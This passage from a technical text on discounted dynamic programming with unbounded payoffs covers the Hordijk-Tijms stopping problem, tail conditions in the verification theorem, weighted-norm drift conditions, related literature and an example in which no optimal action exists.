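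For $\delta = 0.5$, the payoffs from stopping in the first four states are 0, 2, 5.33 and 12. Discounted to state 1, these payoffs are 0, 1, 1.33 and 1.5. The discounted payoff from waiting until state 100 is 1.98.

In general, a decision maker in state $i$ who plans to stop in state $n$ can expect

$$\delta^{n-i}\left(1-\frac1n\right)\delta^{-n} = \left(1-\frac1n\right)\delta^{-i}.$$

This comes as close to $\delta^{-i}$ as one likes, so $v^*(i) \ge \delta^{-i}$. Any policy, even one that randomises or uses the history, earns $\delta^{-i}\sum_n p_n(1-1/n)$, where $p_n$ is the probability that it stops in state $n$. The probabilities sum to at most 1 and every factor $1-1/n$ is below 1, so the total is strictly less than $\delta^{-i}$. Hence $v^*(i) = \delta^{-i}$, and no policy attains it.

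The value function solves the Bellman equation:

$$\max\left\{\left(1-\frac1i\right)\delta^{-i},\ \delta\cdot\delta^{-(i+1)}\right\} = \delta^{-i}.$$

The second term is larger at every state, so the only greedy policy is to always continue. This policy earns 0, the least any policy can earn, even though each of its decisions is optimal in the one-period problem.

The failure here arises only because payoffs are unbounded. Each state has two actions, so the maximum always exists, and the continuity conditions for bounded problems hold automatically because the states are isolated and there are finitely many actions.

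The lack of an optimal policy is also more serious than state 1 alone suggests. When payoffs are bounded, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ some stationary policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value at all states, but here no stationary policy does so for any $\varepsilon$. A stationary policy without randomisation that stops in only finitely many states earns nothing from any state beyond the last of them. One that stops in infinitely many falls short by $\delta^{-i}/i$ in each of those states $i$, and this gap grows without limit. For $\delta = 0.5$, it is 102.4 in state 10. A policy that depends on the starting state can do better by waiting longer when that state is higher.

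Cyrus Derman published an example with unbounded costs in 1965, but Hordijk and Tijms (1972) explain, in the journal version of their note, that it proves less than theirs. Derman's example shows that there may be no optimal policy among those that are stationary and do not randomise. His problem does have an optimal policy, however. Taking the second of two actions with probability $1/(2+t)$ at date $t$ is optimal because its expected cost is $-\infty$.

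Randomising over dates also gave an infinite value in the problem with stopping payoff $i\delta^{-i}$. Derman's example thus did not settle whether an optimal policy must exist when the value is finite. Hordijk and Tijms showed that one need not exist.

### The verification theorem

For bounded payoffs, we proved that a solution equals the value and that its greedy policy is optimal. The proof expanded the equation period by period and let the tail go to zero. The expansion still works for unbounded functions, but the tail now needs a condition, and the two directions of the proof need different conditions.

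Let $v$ be a real-valued solution of $v = Tv$. Assume that the expectations below are finite and that, as $n$ grows, the expected payoffs of each policy over $n$ periods converge to the policy's value, which may be infinite.

**Upper bound.** Suppose that, for every starting state $s$ and every policy $\pi$ with $v_\pi(s) > -\infty$,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \delta^n E_\pi[v(s_n)] \ge 0.$$

Then $v \ge v^*$.

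The condition requires the upper limit of the tail $\delta^n E_\pi[v(s_n)]$ to be non-negative. If a policy $\pi$ has $v_\pi(s) = -\infty$, then $v(s) \ge v_\pi(s)$ holds trivially. Otherwise, the expansion shows that $v(s)$ is at least the expected discounted payoffs of $\pi$ over the first $n$ periods plus the tail. As $n$ goes to infinity along dates at which the tail approaches its upper limit, the payoffs converge to $v_\pi(s)$ and the tail to something non-negative, so $v(s) \ge v_\pi(s)$. This holds for every policy, so $v \ge v^*$.

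**Attainment.** Suppose that $f$ is a greedy policy for $v$ and that, for every starting state,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \delta^n E_f[v(s_n)] \le 0.$$

Then $v \le v_f \le v^*$.

Under a greedy policy, the expansion is an equality for every $n$. Since $v(s)$ does not depend on $n$ and the payoffs converge to $v_f(s)$, the tail also has a limit. If that limit is at most zero, then $v_f(s) \ge v(s)$. The second inequality, $v_f \le v^*$, holds for every policy by the definition of $v^*$.

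If both conditions hold, then $v^* \le v \le v_f \le v^*$, so $v$ is the value function and $f$ is optimal. At most one solution with a greedy policy can meet both conditions, because any that does equals $v^*$.

The upper bound requires that the tail $\delta^n E[v(s_n)]$ not be negative in the limit under any policy, and a non-negative solution $v$ always satisfies this condition. Attainment requires that the tail not be positive in the limit under a single policy, which is always true if $v$ is non-positive. The usual tail condition, $\delta^n E[v(s_n)] \to 0$ under every policy, guarantees both.

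For deterministic problems, Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Singh combine the two requirements in a terminal condition on all paths. The upper limit of the discounted solution must be zero along every path, except that it may be negative if the path earns $-\infty$. They also prove that, under further assumptions, the value function must satisfy this condition. Some such assumption is needed, because in the Hordijk and Tijms problem the value function violates the condition on the path that never stops. Others, such as Kamihigashi (2013) in *Elementary Results on Solutions to the Bellman Equation of Dynamic Programming*, impose tail conditions on all policies to single out one solution without topological assumptions.

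### Which condition fails where

Each example violates exactly one of the two conditions.

| Problem | Solution | Compared with the value | Condition that fails | Tail that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payoffs, $x \to x+1$ | $c/\delta^x$, $c>0$ | too high | attainment | stays at $c/\delta^x$ |
| No payoffs, $x \to x+1$ | $c/\delta^x$, $c<0$ | too low | upper bound | stays at $c/\delta^x$ |
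| Costly pushing, $\delta=0.5$, $\gamma=2$ | $-2s^2$ | too low | upper bound | $-2^{n+1}s^2$ if the decision maker never pushes |
| Fish stock | $12.5s-0.15625s^2$ | too low above 40 | upper bound | falls to $-\infty$ if the owner starts above 40 and catches 10 a year |
| Payoff $s$, growth factor 1.2, $\delta=0.9$ | $-12.5s$ | too low (the value is infinite) | upper bound | $-12.5 \cdot 1.08^n s$ |
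| Hordijk and Tijms | $\delta^{-i}$ | correct | attainment | stays at $\delta^{-i}$ if the decision maker never stops |

In the pushing problem, testing the tail along the optimal policy shows that the solution is false. Along the policy that is greedy for that solution, the tail vanishes because the state stays constant. The same happens in the fish problem. Checking only the greedy policy can therefore confirm that some policy earns the solution's value, but not that no policy earns more.

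The function $-2s^2$ is the best payoff among policies that keep the state from growing too fast, meaning those under which $\delta^n s_n^2$ tends to 0. The theorem's proof of the upper bound applies to each policy separately, so no such policy has a payoff above $-2s^2$, and the greedy policy for $-2s^2$ is one of them.

In the Hordijk and Tijms problem, the equation also has solutions that are too high. Substituting $v(i) = g(i)\delta^{-i}$ turns the equation into $g(i) = \max\{1-1/i,\ g(i+1)\}$. Since $g$ never increases and $g(i) \ge 1-1/i$ for every $i$, we have $g \ge 1$ everywhere. The maximum is therefore always $g(i+1)$, so $g$ is constant, and the solutions are exactly the functions $c\,\delta^{-i}$ with $c \ge 1$. They all pass the upper-bound test and have the same worthless greedy policy. The smallest, $\delta^{-i}$, is the value function, as it must be when payoffs are non-negative.

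### Where a policy loses value

Failing the attainment condition does not prove that a solution is wrong, since $\delta^{-i}$ is right. It proves that the greedy policy earns less than the solution promises, and the tail gives the exact shortfall. This extends to policies that are not greedy. Suppose that $v^*$ solves the Bellman equation and that the payoffs of policy $\pi$ have a finite expected total in absolute value. At each date the policy may pick an action that falls short of the maximum in the equation. Call the expected shortfall, discounted to today, $\ell_t \ge 0$. Expanding as before and letting $n$ go to infinity gives

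$$v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\ell_t + \lim_{n\to\infty}\delta^n E_\pi[v^*(s_n)].$$

The limit on the right cannot be negative, because $v^*(s_n)$ is at least what $\pi$ earns after date $n$, and the discounted value of those later earnings tends to 0. So a policy can lose value only through bad choices and through postponing for ever. For the Hordijk and Tijms problem with $\delta = 0.5$, starting in state 1, the value of 2 splits up as follows.

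| Policy | Earned | Lost by stopping too early | Left in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in state 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop in state 10 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stop in state 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in state 10, stop on heads, otherwise never stop | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A policy is optimal exactly when both kinds of loss are zero. Hordijk (1975) states this in *Convergent Dynamic Programming* for countably many states, if the total absolute payoff has a finite expectation under every policy. Hordijk calls a policy conserving if it is greedy for $v^*$ at every state it can reach, and equalizing if its tail vanishes. The terms are adapted from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's work on gambling. In the table, stopping in any state is equalizing but not conserving, and never stopping is conserving but not equalizing.

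Under the same assumption, Hordijk proves that if any optimal policy exists, a stationary one does too. This theorem does not cover Derman's problem, because the expected total of its payoffs is infinite.

### Spurious solutions next to a well-behaved value

Extra solutions are not confined to strange models. Take again the problem in which a single action pays $s$ and moves the state to $1.05s$, with $\delta = 0.9$. The value is $18.2s$, and its tail shrinks by the factor $0.945$ each period. But for every $c$ the function

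$$v(s) = 18.2s + c\,s^{2.16}$$

solves the equation as well (with rounded coefficients), because $0.9 \cdot 1.05^{2.16}$ is 1 up to rounding. The extra term has the same present value at every date, so the solution is too high for $c > 0$ and too low for $c < 0$.

The difference $h$ between any two solutions of this equation satisfies $h(s) = 0.9\,h(1.05s)$. Wherever $h$ is not zero, it grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ each period while the state grows by a factor of only 1.05, so $h$ grows like $s^{2.16}$ along the path. The true value is therefore the only solution that grows no faster than $s^2$.

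## Which limits on growth restore a unique solution?

When the payoff is $s$, the state $s$ grows by 5 per cent each period and $\delta = 0.9$, limiting how fast a solution can grow with $s$ is enough to single out the true value. General Markov decision processes need two limits, one on how fast payoffs grow across states and one on how fast the system can move towards states with large payoffs.

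### Measuring functions against a weight

Choose a weight function $w$ with $w(s) \ge 1$ at every state, and measure the size of a function $f$ by

$$\|f\|_w = \sup_s \frac{|f(s)|}{w(s)}.$$

This is the weighted sup norm. It is finite exactly when some multiple of $w$ bounds $|f|$, and $f$ is then called $w$-bounded. With $w(s) = 1+|s|$, the unbounded function $3s-7$ has norm 7, while $s^2$ has infinite norm.

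The bound on payoffs now gives way to two conditions, which must hold for every state and action:

$$|r(s,a)| \le M w(s), \qquad \int w\,dQ(\cdot|s,a) \le \lambda w(s) \ \text{ with } \delta\lambda < 1.$$

The second is the drift condition. The expected weight may grow, but only more slowly than discounting shrinks it.

Dividing the Bellman equation by $w$ shows why these conditions help. If $\tilde v = v/w$, the equation becomes

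$$\tilde v(s) = \sup_a\left\{\frac{r(s,a)}{w(s)} + \delta\int \frac{w(s')}{w(s)}\,\tilde v(s')\,dQ(s'|s,a)\right\}.$$

The payoffs in this rescaled problem lie between $-M$ and $M$. The factors that multiply future values add up to a discount factor that varies with the state and action but never exceeds $\delta\lambda$.

### The proof

Let $f$ and $g$ be $w$-bounded, and write $c = \|f-g\|_w$. Then $f \le g + cw$ at every state. Adding $cw$ to $g$ adds $\delta c\int w\,dQ \le \delta\lambda c\,w(s)$ at most to the expression inside the Bellman operator, whichever action the decision maker takes. Since $T$ is monotone,

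$$Tf \le T(g+cw) \le Tg + \delta\lambda c\,w.$$

Swapping $f$ and $g$ gives the reverse inequality, so $\|Tf-Tg\|_w \le \delta\lambda\|f-g\|_w$, and $T$ is a contraction of modulus $\delta\lambda$. It also maps $w$-bounded functions to $w$-bounded functions, because $|Tf| \le (M+\delta\lambda\|f\|_w)w$. The space of these functions is complete, since dividing by $w$ turns it into the space of bounded functions. Banach's theorem therefore gives exactly one $w$-bounded solution $v$. From $v = Tv$ comes $\|v\|_w \le M + \delta\lambda\|v\|_w$, or

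$$|v(s)| \le \frac{M w(s)}{1-\delta\lambda}.$$

It remains to show that $v$ is the value function. Under any policy $\pi$, the drift condition applies at each date whatever the history, so $E_\pi[w(s_n)] \le \lambda^n w(s)$. Hence

$$\delta^n E_\pi|v(s_n)| \le (\delta\lambda)^n\,\frac{M w(s)}{1-\delta\lambda} \to 0.$$

The tail condition therefore holds for every policy, with a known rate of convergence. The same estimate shows that the expected discounted payoff at date $t$ is at most $M(\delta\lambda)^t w(s)$ in absolute value, so every policy has a finite value. The verification theorem then gives $v \ge v^*$.

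For the other direction, choose at each state an action that comes within $\varepsilon(1-\delta\lambda)w(s)$ of the supremum. The discounted expected losses from these choices add up to at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^\infty \varepsilon(1-\delta\lambda)(\delta\lambda)^t w(s) = \varepsilon w(s).$$

The policy therefore earns at least $v - \varepsilon w$, and since $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, $v = v^*$. On a continuum of states, measurability needs the same care as in the bounded case.

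The proof requires only that $w$ be positive, not that $w \ge 1$. For the state that grows by 5 per cent, take $w(s) = s^p$. The drift condition holds with $\lambda = 1.05^p$, and the modulus is 0.945 for $p = 1$, 0.992 for $p = 2$ and 1 for $p \approx 2.16$. A faster-growing weight rules out more rival solutions but makes it harder to keep the modulus below 1. The rival solutions contain a multiple of $s^{2.16}$, the power at which the modulus reaches 1.

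The stopping problem of Hordijk and Tijms has no optimal policy, and the smallest possible value of $\delta\lambda$ for it is exactly 1. Its stopping payoffs grow like $\delta^{-i}$, so any weight that bounds them needs $\lambda \ge 1/\delta$, and $w(i) = \delta^{-i}$ attains this minimum.

### When the weight also rises by a constant

In most models the natural weight satisfies only a looser bound, $\int w\,dQ \le \lambda w + b$ with $b > 0$, because noise or new arrivals push the system up a little even from states where $w$ is small. If $\delta\lambda < 1$, a larger weight satisfies the stricter drift condition.

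Pick $\lambda'$ above 1 and at least $\lambda$, with $\delta\lambda' < 1$, and let $w' = w + c$ with $c = b/(\lambda'-1)$. Then $b + c = \lambda' c$, and

$$\int w'\,dQ \le \lambda w + b + c \le \lambda' w + \lambda' c = \lambda' w'.$$

The payoff bound still holds with $w'$ in place of $w$ because $w' \ge w$. The factor $\lambda'$ must exceed 1 to cover $b$, because the constant $c$ does not shrink from one period to the next. A larger $c$ allows $\lambda'$ to be closer to 1, which brings the modulus closer to $\delta$.

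van Nunen and Wessels (1978), in *A Note on Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, use this device for a queue whose server the decision maker can switch on and off. Costs are proportional to the number of customers $n$, and the weight is $n + c$. With the server off, the next event is an arrival, so the weight rises from $n+c$ to $n+1+c$. The proportional rise is largest when the queue is empty, where the drift condition requires $c \ge 1/(\lambda'-1)$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a target modulus of 0.95, this means $c \ge 18$.

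### An autoregressive example

The state $s$ is a real number that partly persists from one period to the next. The decision maker nudges it by an action $a$ between $-1$ and $1$, and noise moves it as well:

$$s' = \rho s + a + \sigma\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a standard normal random variable. The payoff is $s$ itself, so neither the gains nor the losses have a bound. Let $\delta = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 1$.

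Since payoffs grow linearly, try $w(s) = K + |s|$. The mean of $|\xi|$ is about 0.80, so $E|s'| \le 0.8|s| + 1.8$, and the drift condition requires

$$K + 1.8 + 0.8|s| \le \lambda(K+|s|).$$

The tightest case is $s = 0$, which gives $\lambda = 1 + 1.8/K$. Any $K$ above about 16.2 makes $\delta\lambda < 1$. With $K = 36$, $\lambda = 1.05$ and the modulus is 0.945.

There is thus exactly one solution that a multiple of $36+|s|$ bounds, and it is enough to find one. Try $v(s) = \alpha s + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$. The best action is $a = 1$ at every state, and the Bellman equation reads

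$$\alpha s + \beta = s + 0.9\,(0.8\alpha s + \alpha + \beta).$$

Matching the coefficients of $s$ gives $\alpha = 1/(1-0.72) = 3.57$, and matching the constants gives $\beta = 9\alpha = 32.14$. So

$$v^*(s) = 3.57s + 32.14,$$

and always pushing up is optimal. As a check, a decision maker who starts at 0 and always pushes up has an expected state of $5(1-0.8^t)$ after $t$ periods, and the discounted sum of these numbers is $5(10-3.57) = 32.14$. The noise plays no part in the value, because the payoff is linear.

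With $M = 1$, the general bound here gives $|v^*(0)| \le 36/0.055 \approx 655$, twenty times the true value. No other choice of $K$ brings the bound below about 647.

Value iteration from zero shows why the norm needs a weight. Each iterate has a different slope from $v^*$, so the largest error over all states is infinite after any number of steps. The weighted error is finite and falls:

| Applications of $T$ | Result | Weighted error | Guaranteed maximum |
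|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0$ | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 1 | $s$ | 2.57 | 3.38 |
| 2 | $1.72s + 0.90$ | 1.85 | 3.19 |
| 10 | $3.44s + 15.38$ | 0.47 | 2.03 |
| 50 | $3.57s + 31.89$ | 0.007 | 0.21 |

### How much persistence is too much

The drift condition can hold even when the system is unstable. With $\rho = 1.05$, the state tends to move away from 0 at 5 per cent a period, but the same weight still works because $E[w(s')] \le 37.8 + 1.05|s| = 1.05(36+|s|)$. The modulus is again 0.945, and the value function is $18.18s + 163.64$.

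Once $\delta\rho \ge 1$, no weight function satisfies both conditions. If $|s| \le Mw(s)$, the drift condition implies $E|s_n| \le M\lambda^n w(s)$. If the decision maker starts at 0 and always pushes up, the expected state grows like $\rho^n$, so $\lambda \ge \rho$ and hence $\delta\lambda \ge \delta\rho \ge 1$.

| $\rho$ | $\lambda$ for $w = 36+|s|$ | $\delta\lambda$ | Linear solution |
|---|---|---|---|
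| 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.945 | $3.57s + 32.14$ |
| 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.945 | $10s + 90$ |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.945 | $18.18s + 163.64$ |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.990 | $100s + 900$ |
| 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.080 | $-12.5s + 112.5$ |

The last solution is spurious. When $\rho = 1.2$, always pushing up gives an expected state of $1.2^t(s+5) - 5$ after $t$ periods, so from any starting point above $-5$, expected payoffs over $n$ periods grow without limit as $n$ grows. The function $-12.5s + 112.5$ still satisfies the Bellman equation, but its greedy policy always pushes the state down, which is the worst possible choice.

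How large the persistence $\rho$ can be also depends on the payoff. If the payoff is $s^2$, the weight $K + s^2$ grows by a factor of about $\rho^2$ per period at large states, so we need $\delta\rho^2 < 1$, or $\rho < 1.054$ when $\delta = 0.9$. If the payoff is $e^s$, we need $\rho < 1$. With $\rho = 0.8$, the expectation of $e^{|s'|}$ is at most $2e^{0.8|s|+1.5}$, which is below $\tfrac12 e^{|s|} + b$ for a large enough $b$, so $e^{|s|}$ plus a large enough constant is a valid weight. With $\rho = 1$, always pushing the state up multiplies the expected payoff by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ every period, and the value is infinite.

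### How the conditions developed

Harrison had no weight function in 1972 and relied mainly on a bound on the expected change in payoff from one period to the next. Subtracting a reference function reduces such a problem to a bounded one. Suppose that $r(s,a)$ stays within a fixed distance of $b(s)$, and that the expected change in $b$ over one period has a bound too. Substituting $v = b/(1-\delta) + u$ into the Bellman equation leaves

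$$u(s) = \sup_a\left\{r(s,a) - b(s) + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left(\int b\,dQ(\cdot|s,a) - b(s)\right) + \delta\int u\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)\right\},$$

in which every payoff is bounded. In the autoregressive example, the expected change in payoff is $(\rho-1)s + a$, which has a bound only if $\rho = 1$. With $b(s) = s$, the equation for $u$ is then $u = \sup_a\{9a + 0.9\int u\,dQ\}$. Its bounded solution is 90, which matches the value $10s + 90$. Harrison's condition excludes $\rho = 0.8$, although payoffs grow more slowly there, because a very high state falls back by an unbounded amount.

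Lippman (1975), in *On Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, introduced a weight. As van Nunen and Wessels restate the conditions, there are a function $w \ge 1$, a whole number $m$ and constants $M$ and $b$ such that

$$|r(s,a)| \le M w(s)^m, \qquad \int w^n\,dQ(\cdot|s,a) \le (w(s)+b)^n \quad \text{for } n = 1,\dots,m.$$

Applying the moment bounds repeatedly gives $E[w(s_t)^m] \le (w(s)+tb)^m$, so expected payoffs can grow at most polynomially with time. In the autoregressive example, the bounds allow $\rho = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$ but not $\rho = 1.05$. Lippman proved that applying $T$ enough times gives a contraction, because discounting eventually outweighs polynomial growth.

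The note by van Nunen and Wessels replaces the $m$ inequalities by a single drift condition. For any $\lambda > 1$ with $\delta\lambda < 1$, choose $c \ge b/(\lambda^{1/m}-1)$. Expanding the power and applying the moment bounds term by term yields

$$\int (w+c)^m\,dQ \le (w+b+c)^m \le \lambda(w+c)^m.$$

So $T$ is already a contraction after one application, in the norm with weight $(w+c)^m$.

The two conditions in this form, with a general positive weight, come from Wessels (1977), *Markov programming by successive approximations with respect to weighted supremum norms*. Wessels includes the discount factor in the transition probabilities, which may therefore add up to less than 1. van Nunen (1976), in *Contracting Markov Decision Processes*, combined this weight with Harrison's shift. The combination is more general than either part. In one of van Nunen's examples, large gains and losses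 nearly cancel in expectation. A shift with constant weight works there, but no weight function works alone, because the drift condition would force the discounted payoffs to shrink geometrically in absolute value, and they shrink only like $1/n^2$.

Boyd (1990), in *Recursive Utility and the Ramsey Problem*, brought the method to economic models in which current utility is a general function of today's consumption and future utility. The operator need not contain a discounted expectation, so Boyd states the condition for an abstract operator: $T$ is monotone, $T0$ is $w$-bounded, and for some $\theta < 1$,

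$$T(f + cw) \le Tf + \theta c w \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

The contraction proof uses only these properties of $T$. In Boyd's main example, the payoff from consumption $x$ grows no faster than $x^\eta$, and consumption grows by a factor of at most $g$ a period. The requirement is $\delta g^\eta < 1$. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $g = 1.2$, a square-root payoff meets this requirement, since $0.9\sqrt{1.2} \approx 0.986$, but a linear payoff does not, since $0.9 \cdot 1.2 = 1.08$. Under the square-root payoff, the value of a state $s$ that grows by 20 per cent a period for ever is about $71\sqrt{s}$.

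Hernandez-Lerma and Munoz de Ozak (1992), in *Discrete-Time Markov Control Processes with Discounted Unbounded Costs*, assume that the weight does not grow in expectation, $\int w\,dQ \le w$, so $\lambda = 1$ and the modulus is $\delta$. They show that the tail condition also follows from a weaker requirement. From every state, the discounted sum of the largest expected costs that any choice of actions can produce at each future date must be finite.

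In a recent application, $\int w\,dQ$ exactly equals $w$. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a controller who learns about a system's unknown parameters $\theta$ from its responses. The state is the controller's belief about $\theta$, with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $P$. The weight is $w = 1 + \|m\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(P)$, which is one plus the expected squared length of $\theta$ given the evidence so far. New observations can raise or lower this expectation, but its average over possible observations equals its current value, whatever the controller does.

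In this model the controller can choose arbitrarily large and costly inputs, so no multiple of $w$ bounds the costs of all actions. The method still works because the one-period cost cancels in the contraction inequality, which involves only differences between candidate functions. $T$ maps the space of $w$-bounded functions into itself if costs are non-negative and, at every state, some input costs at most a fixed multiple of $w$.

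### Growth that depends on the regime

The drift condition must hold at every state, which seems too strict for a system that alternates between fast and slow growth. Suppose the payoff is $s$, which grows by 20 per cent in an expansion and shrinks by 5 per cent in a recession. The next period is equally likely to be an expansion or a recession, and $\delta = 0.9$. With $w = s$, the drift condition fails in expansions because $0.9 \cdot 1.2 = 1.08 > 1$.

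Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, measures the distance between two functions separately in each regime, which gives a vector with one entry per regime. The operator then satisfies $d(Tf,Tg) \le B\,d(f,g)$, where $B$ is a matrix with non-negative entries. Each entry of $B$ is the probability of moving from one regime to another, times the discount factor, times the largest possible growth of the weight along the way. In the example,

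$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.54 & 0.54 \\ 0.4275 & 0.4275 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Toda calls $T$ a Perov contraction if the spectral radius of $B$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The powers $B^k$ then shrink to zero, so some power of $T$ is an ordinary contraction, and $T$ has exactly one fixed point. Here the spectral radius is 0.9675. The value is $34.2s$ in an expansion and $27.3s$ in a recession.

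The difference matters for savings problems. Toda notes that at a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the usual condition with a regime-independent weight caps the expected gross return at about 1.05 in every regime, and expected stock returns can easily exceed that. The spectral condition restricts only a long-run average, and it is also close to necessary. If the saver has no income besides investment returns, the utility of consuming $c$ is $c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$ with $0 < \gamma < 1$, and the spectral radius exceeds 1, then the saver can make expected utility arbitrarily large by saving everything until a distant enough date and consuming it all at once.

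The matrix condition, which Toda presents as weaker than the uniform drift condition, is weaker only for a fixed weight. The difference disappears if the weight can depend on the regime. In the example, let $w = 1.2s$ in expansions and $0.95s$ in recessions. The average of these factors is 1.075, so the expected weight next period is $1.2s \cdot 1.075$ from an expansion and $0.95s \cdot 1.075$ from a recession. The expected weight grows by the factor 1.075 in both regimes, and the uniform drift condition holds with $\delta\lambda = 0.9675$.

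The same construction works for any finite number of regimes if Toda's weight is multiplied by a positive vector $h$ with $Bh \le \theta h$ for some $\theta < 1$. Such a vector exists whenever the spectral radius of $B$ is below 1. Any problem the matrix test covers can therefore also be handled with a suitable single weight, but with the test, the user doesn't have to find that weight. A general result of this kind was known by 1977, when van Nunen and Wessels reported in the *Proceedings of the Advanced Seminar on Markov Decision Theory*, edited by Tijms and Wessels, that if several applications of $T$ together shrink distances in one weighted norm, a single application shrinks them in another.

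### A unique solution without an optimal policy

All these conditions limit growth, and none guarantees that some action attains the maximum. Suppose the action in the autoregressive example must lie strictly between $-1$ and $1$. The weight, the modulus and the solution $3.57s + 32.14$ stay the same, but no policy earns that value. Always choosing $a = 0.99$ falls short by 0.32 at every state, and any policy can be improved by choosing slightly larger actions.

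In general, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some stationary policy still earns at least $v^* - \varepsilon w$, as van Nunen and Wessels prove for countable state spaces. The shortfall is small relative to the weight $w$, but it may be large in absolute terms at states where $w$ is large.

An optimal policy requires further assumptions about actions and continuity. Hernandez-Lerma and Munoz de Ozak assume that transitions are weakly continuous and that costs are non-negative and lower semicontinuous, meaning that they never jump up at a limit. They also assume that, for any given amount, the actions costing no more than that amount form a compact set. Since costs are non-negative, payoffs in their model are at most zero. If payoffs are unbounded above, weak continuity of the transitions is no longer enough.

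## Why can an optimal action fail to exist even when the equation has a solution?

When payoffs are bounded, some action attains the maximum in the Bellman equation if action sets are compact, payoffs are upper semicontinuous and transitions are weakly continuous. These conditions are not enough when payoffs are unbounded above, even if a weight function makes the Bellman operator a contraction. Weak continuity guarantees that expectations vary continuously with the action only for bounded continuous functions. A sequence of actions can therefore yield larger and larger prizes with smaller and smaller probabilities, so that the expected prize does not shrink, yet converge to an action that yields no prize.

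### An expected payoff that vanishes at the limit

In a start state, the decision maker picks an action from the set $\{0, 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots\}$ and receives no immediate payoff. Action $1/n$ leads to state $n$ with probability $\tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)$ and otherwise to state 0. Action 0 always leads to state 0. State $n$ gives a payoff of $n$ once, and the system then moves to state 0, where it stays with no further payoff.

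Action $1/n$ is worth $\delta \cdot n \cdot \tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n) = \delta(1-\tfrac1n)$. With $\delta = 0.9$ the values are:

| Action | Probability of a prize | Prize | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 1/100 | 0.0099 | 100 | 0.891 |
| 1/1000 | 0.000999 | 1,000 | 0.8991 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The supremum is 0.9, and no action attains it. Randomising does not help, because an average of numbers below 0.9 is below 0.9. Using the history does not help either, because there is only one decision to make.

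All the conditions that the report has imposed so far hold.

- The action set is compact, because the actions $1/n$ converge to 0 and 0 belongs to the set.
- The payoff is continuous. The start state pays 0 whatever the action, and the states are isolated points.
- Transitions are weakly continuous. For a bounded function $f$, the expectation after action $1/n$ differs from $f(0)$ by $\tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)(f(n)-f(0))$, which tends to 0.
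- The drift condition holds with $\lambda = 1$. Take $w(n) = n$ for $n \ge 1$, $w(0) = 1$ and a weight of 2 at the start. The expected weight after action $1/n$ is $2 - 2/n + 1/n^2$, which is at most 2, and from every other state the weight does not rise. Payoffs never exceed $w$.

The Bellman operator is thus a contraction of modulus $\delta$, and the equation has exactly one $w$-bounded solution, the value function, with $v(0) = 0$, $v(n) = n$ and $v(\text{start}) = \delta$. There is no greedy action at the start, even though the tail is zero after two periods. In the stopping problem of Hordijk and Tijms, by contrast, a greedy policy existed but earned nothing because its tail did not vanish.

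Stronger continuity of the transition probabilities would not guarantee an optimal action. The probability of any event after action $1/n$ differs from its probability after action 0 by at most $\tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)$, so the probabilities converge uniformly over all events. Neither of the two standard sets of continuity assumptions requires convergence this strong.

Suppose we cap prizes at a whole number $K \ge 2$. Then the best action is $1/K$, which is worth $\delta(1-1/K)$. As $K$ increases, the best action converges to action 0, which is worth nothing.

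Dividing by the weight function does not avoid the problem either. Bäuerle and colleagues credit van der Wal with observing that this division, together with one extra absorbing state, turns the model into an equivalent one with bounded payoffs. In the rescaled example, action $1/n$ leads to state $n$ with probability $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1n)$, and state $n$ pays 1. As $n$ grows, about half the probability goes to higher and higher states, but action 0, the limit of these actions, never leads to any of them. Payoffs are now bounded, but transitions are no longer weakly continuous, so the theorem for bounded payoffs does not apply.

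### Uniform integrability

A function $f$ is uniformly integrable with respect to distributions $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ if

$$\lim_{K\to\infty}\ \sup_{n}\ \int_{\{|f|\ge K\}} |f|\,d\mu_n = 0.$$

The integral is the part of the expectation of $|f|$ that comes from values of at least $K$. For a single distribution with a finite expectation, this part tends to 0 as $K$ grows. Uniform integrability requires one threshold to work for all the distributions. The asymptotic form replaces the supremum over $n$ with the upper limit as $n \to \infty$, so finitely many distributions may violate the bound.

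In the example, let $f$ be the value function $v$ and let $\mu_n$ be the distribution of the next state after action $1/n$. Prizes of at least $K$ contribute 0 to the expected prize if $n < K$ and $1 - 1/n$ if $n \ge K$. For every $K$, the supremum of this contribution over $n$ and its upper limit as $n \to \infty$ are both 1, so the example fails both forms.

The expected prize also drops by exactly 1 at the limit, from values close to 1 to 0. This is no coincidence. Let $f$ be non-negative and continuous with finite expectations, let $\mu_n$ converge weakly to $\mu$, and write

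$$\int f\,d\mu_n = \int \min(f,K)\,d\mu_n + \int (f-K)^+\,d\mu_n,$$

where $(f-K)^+$ is the excess of $f$ over $K$, or 0 if there is none. The capped function is bounded and continuous, so its expectation converges to $\int\min(f,K)\,d\mu$, which is close to $\int f\,d\mu$ for large $K$. Any jump in the expectation must therefore come from the excess, however high the cap. Hence the expectations of a non-negative continuous function converge exactly when the function is asymptotically uniformly integrable.

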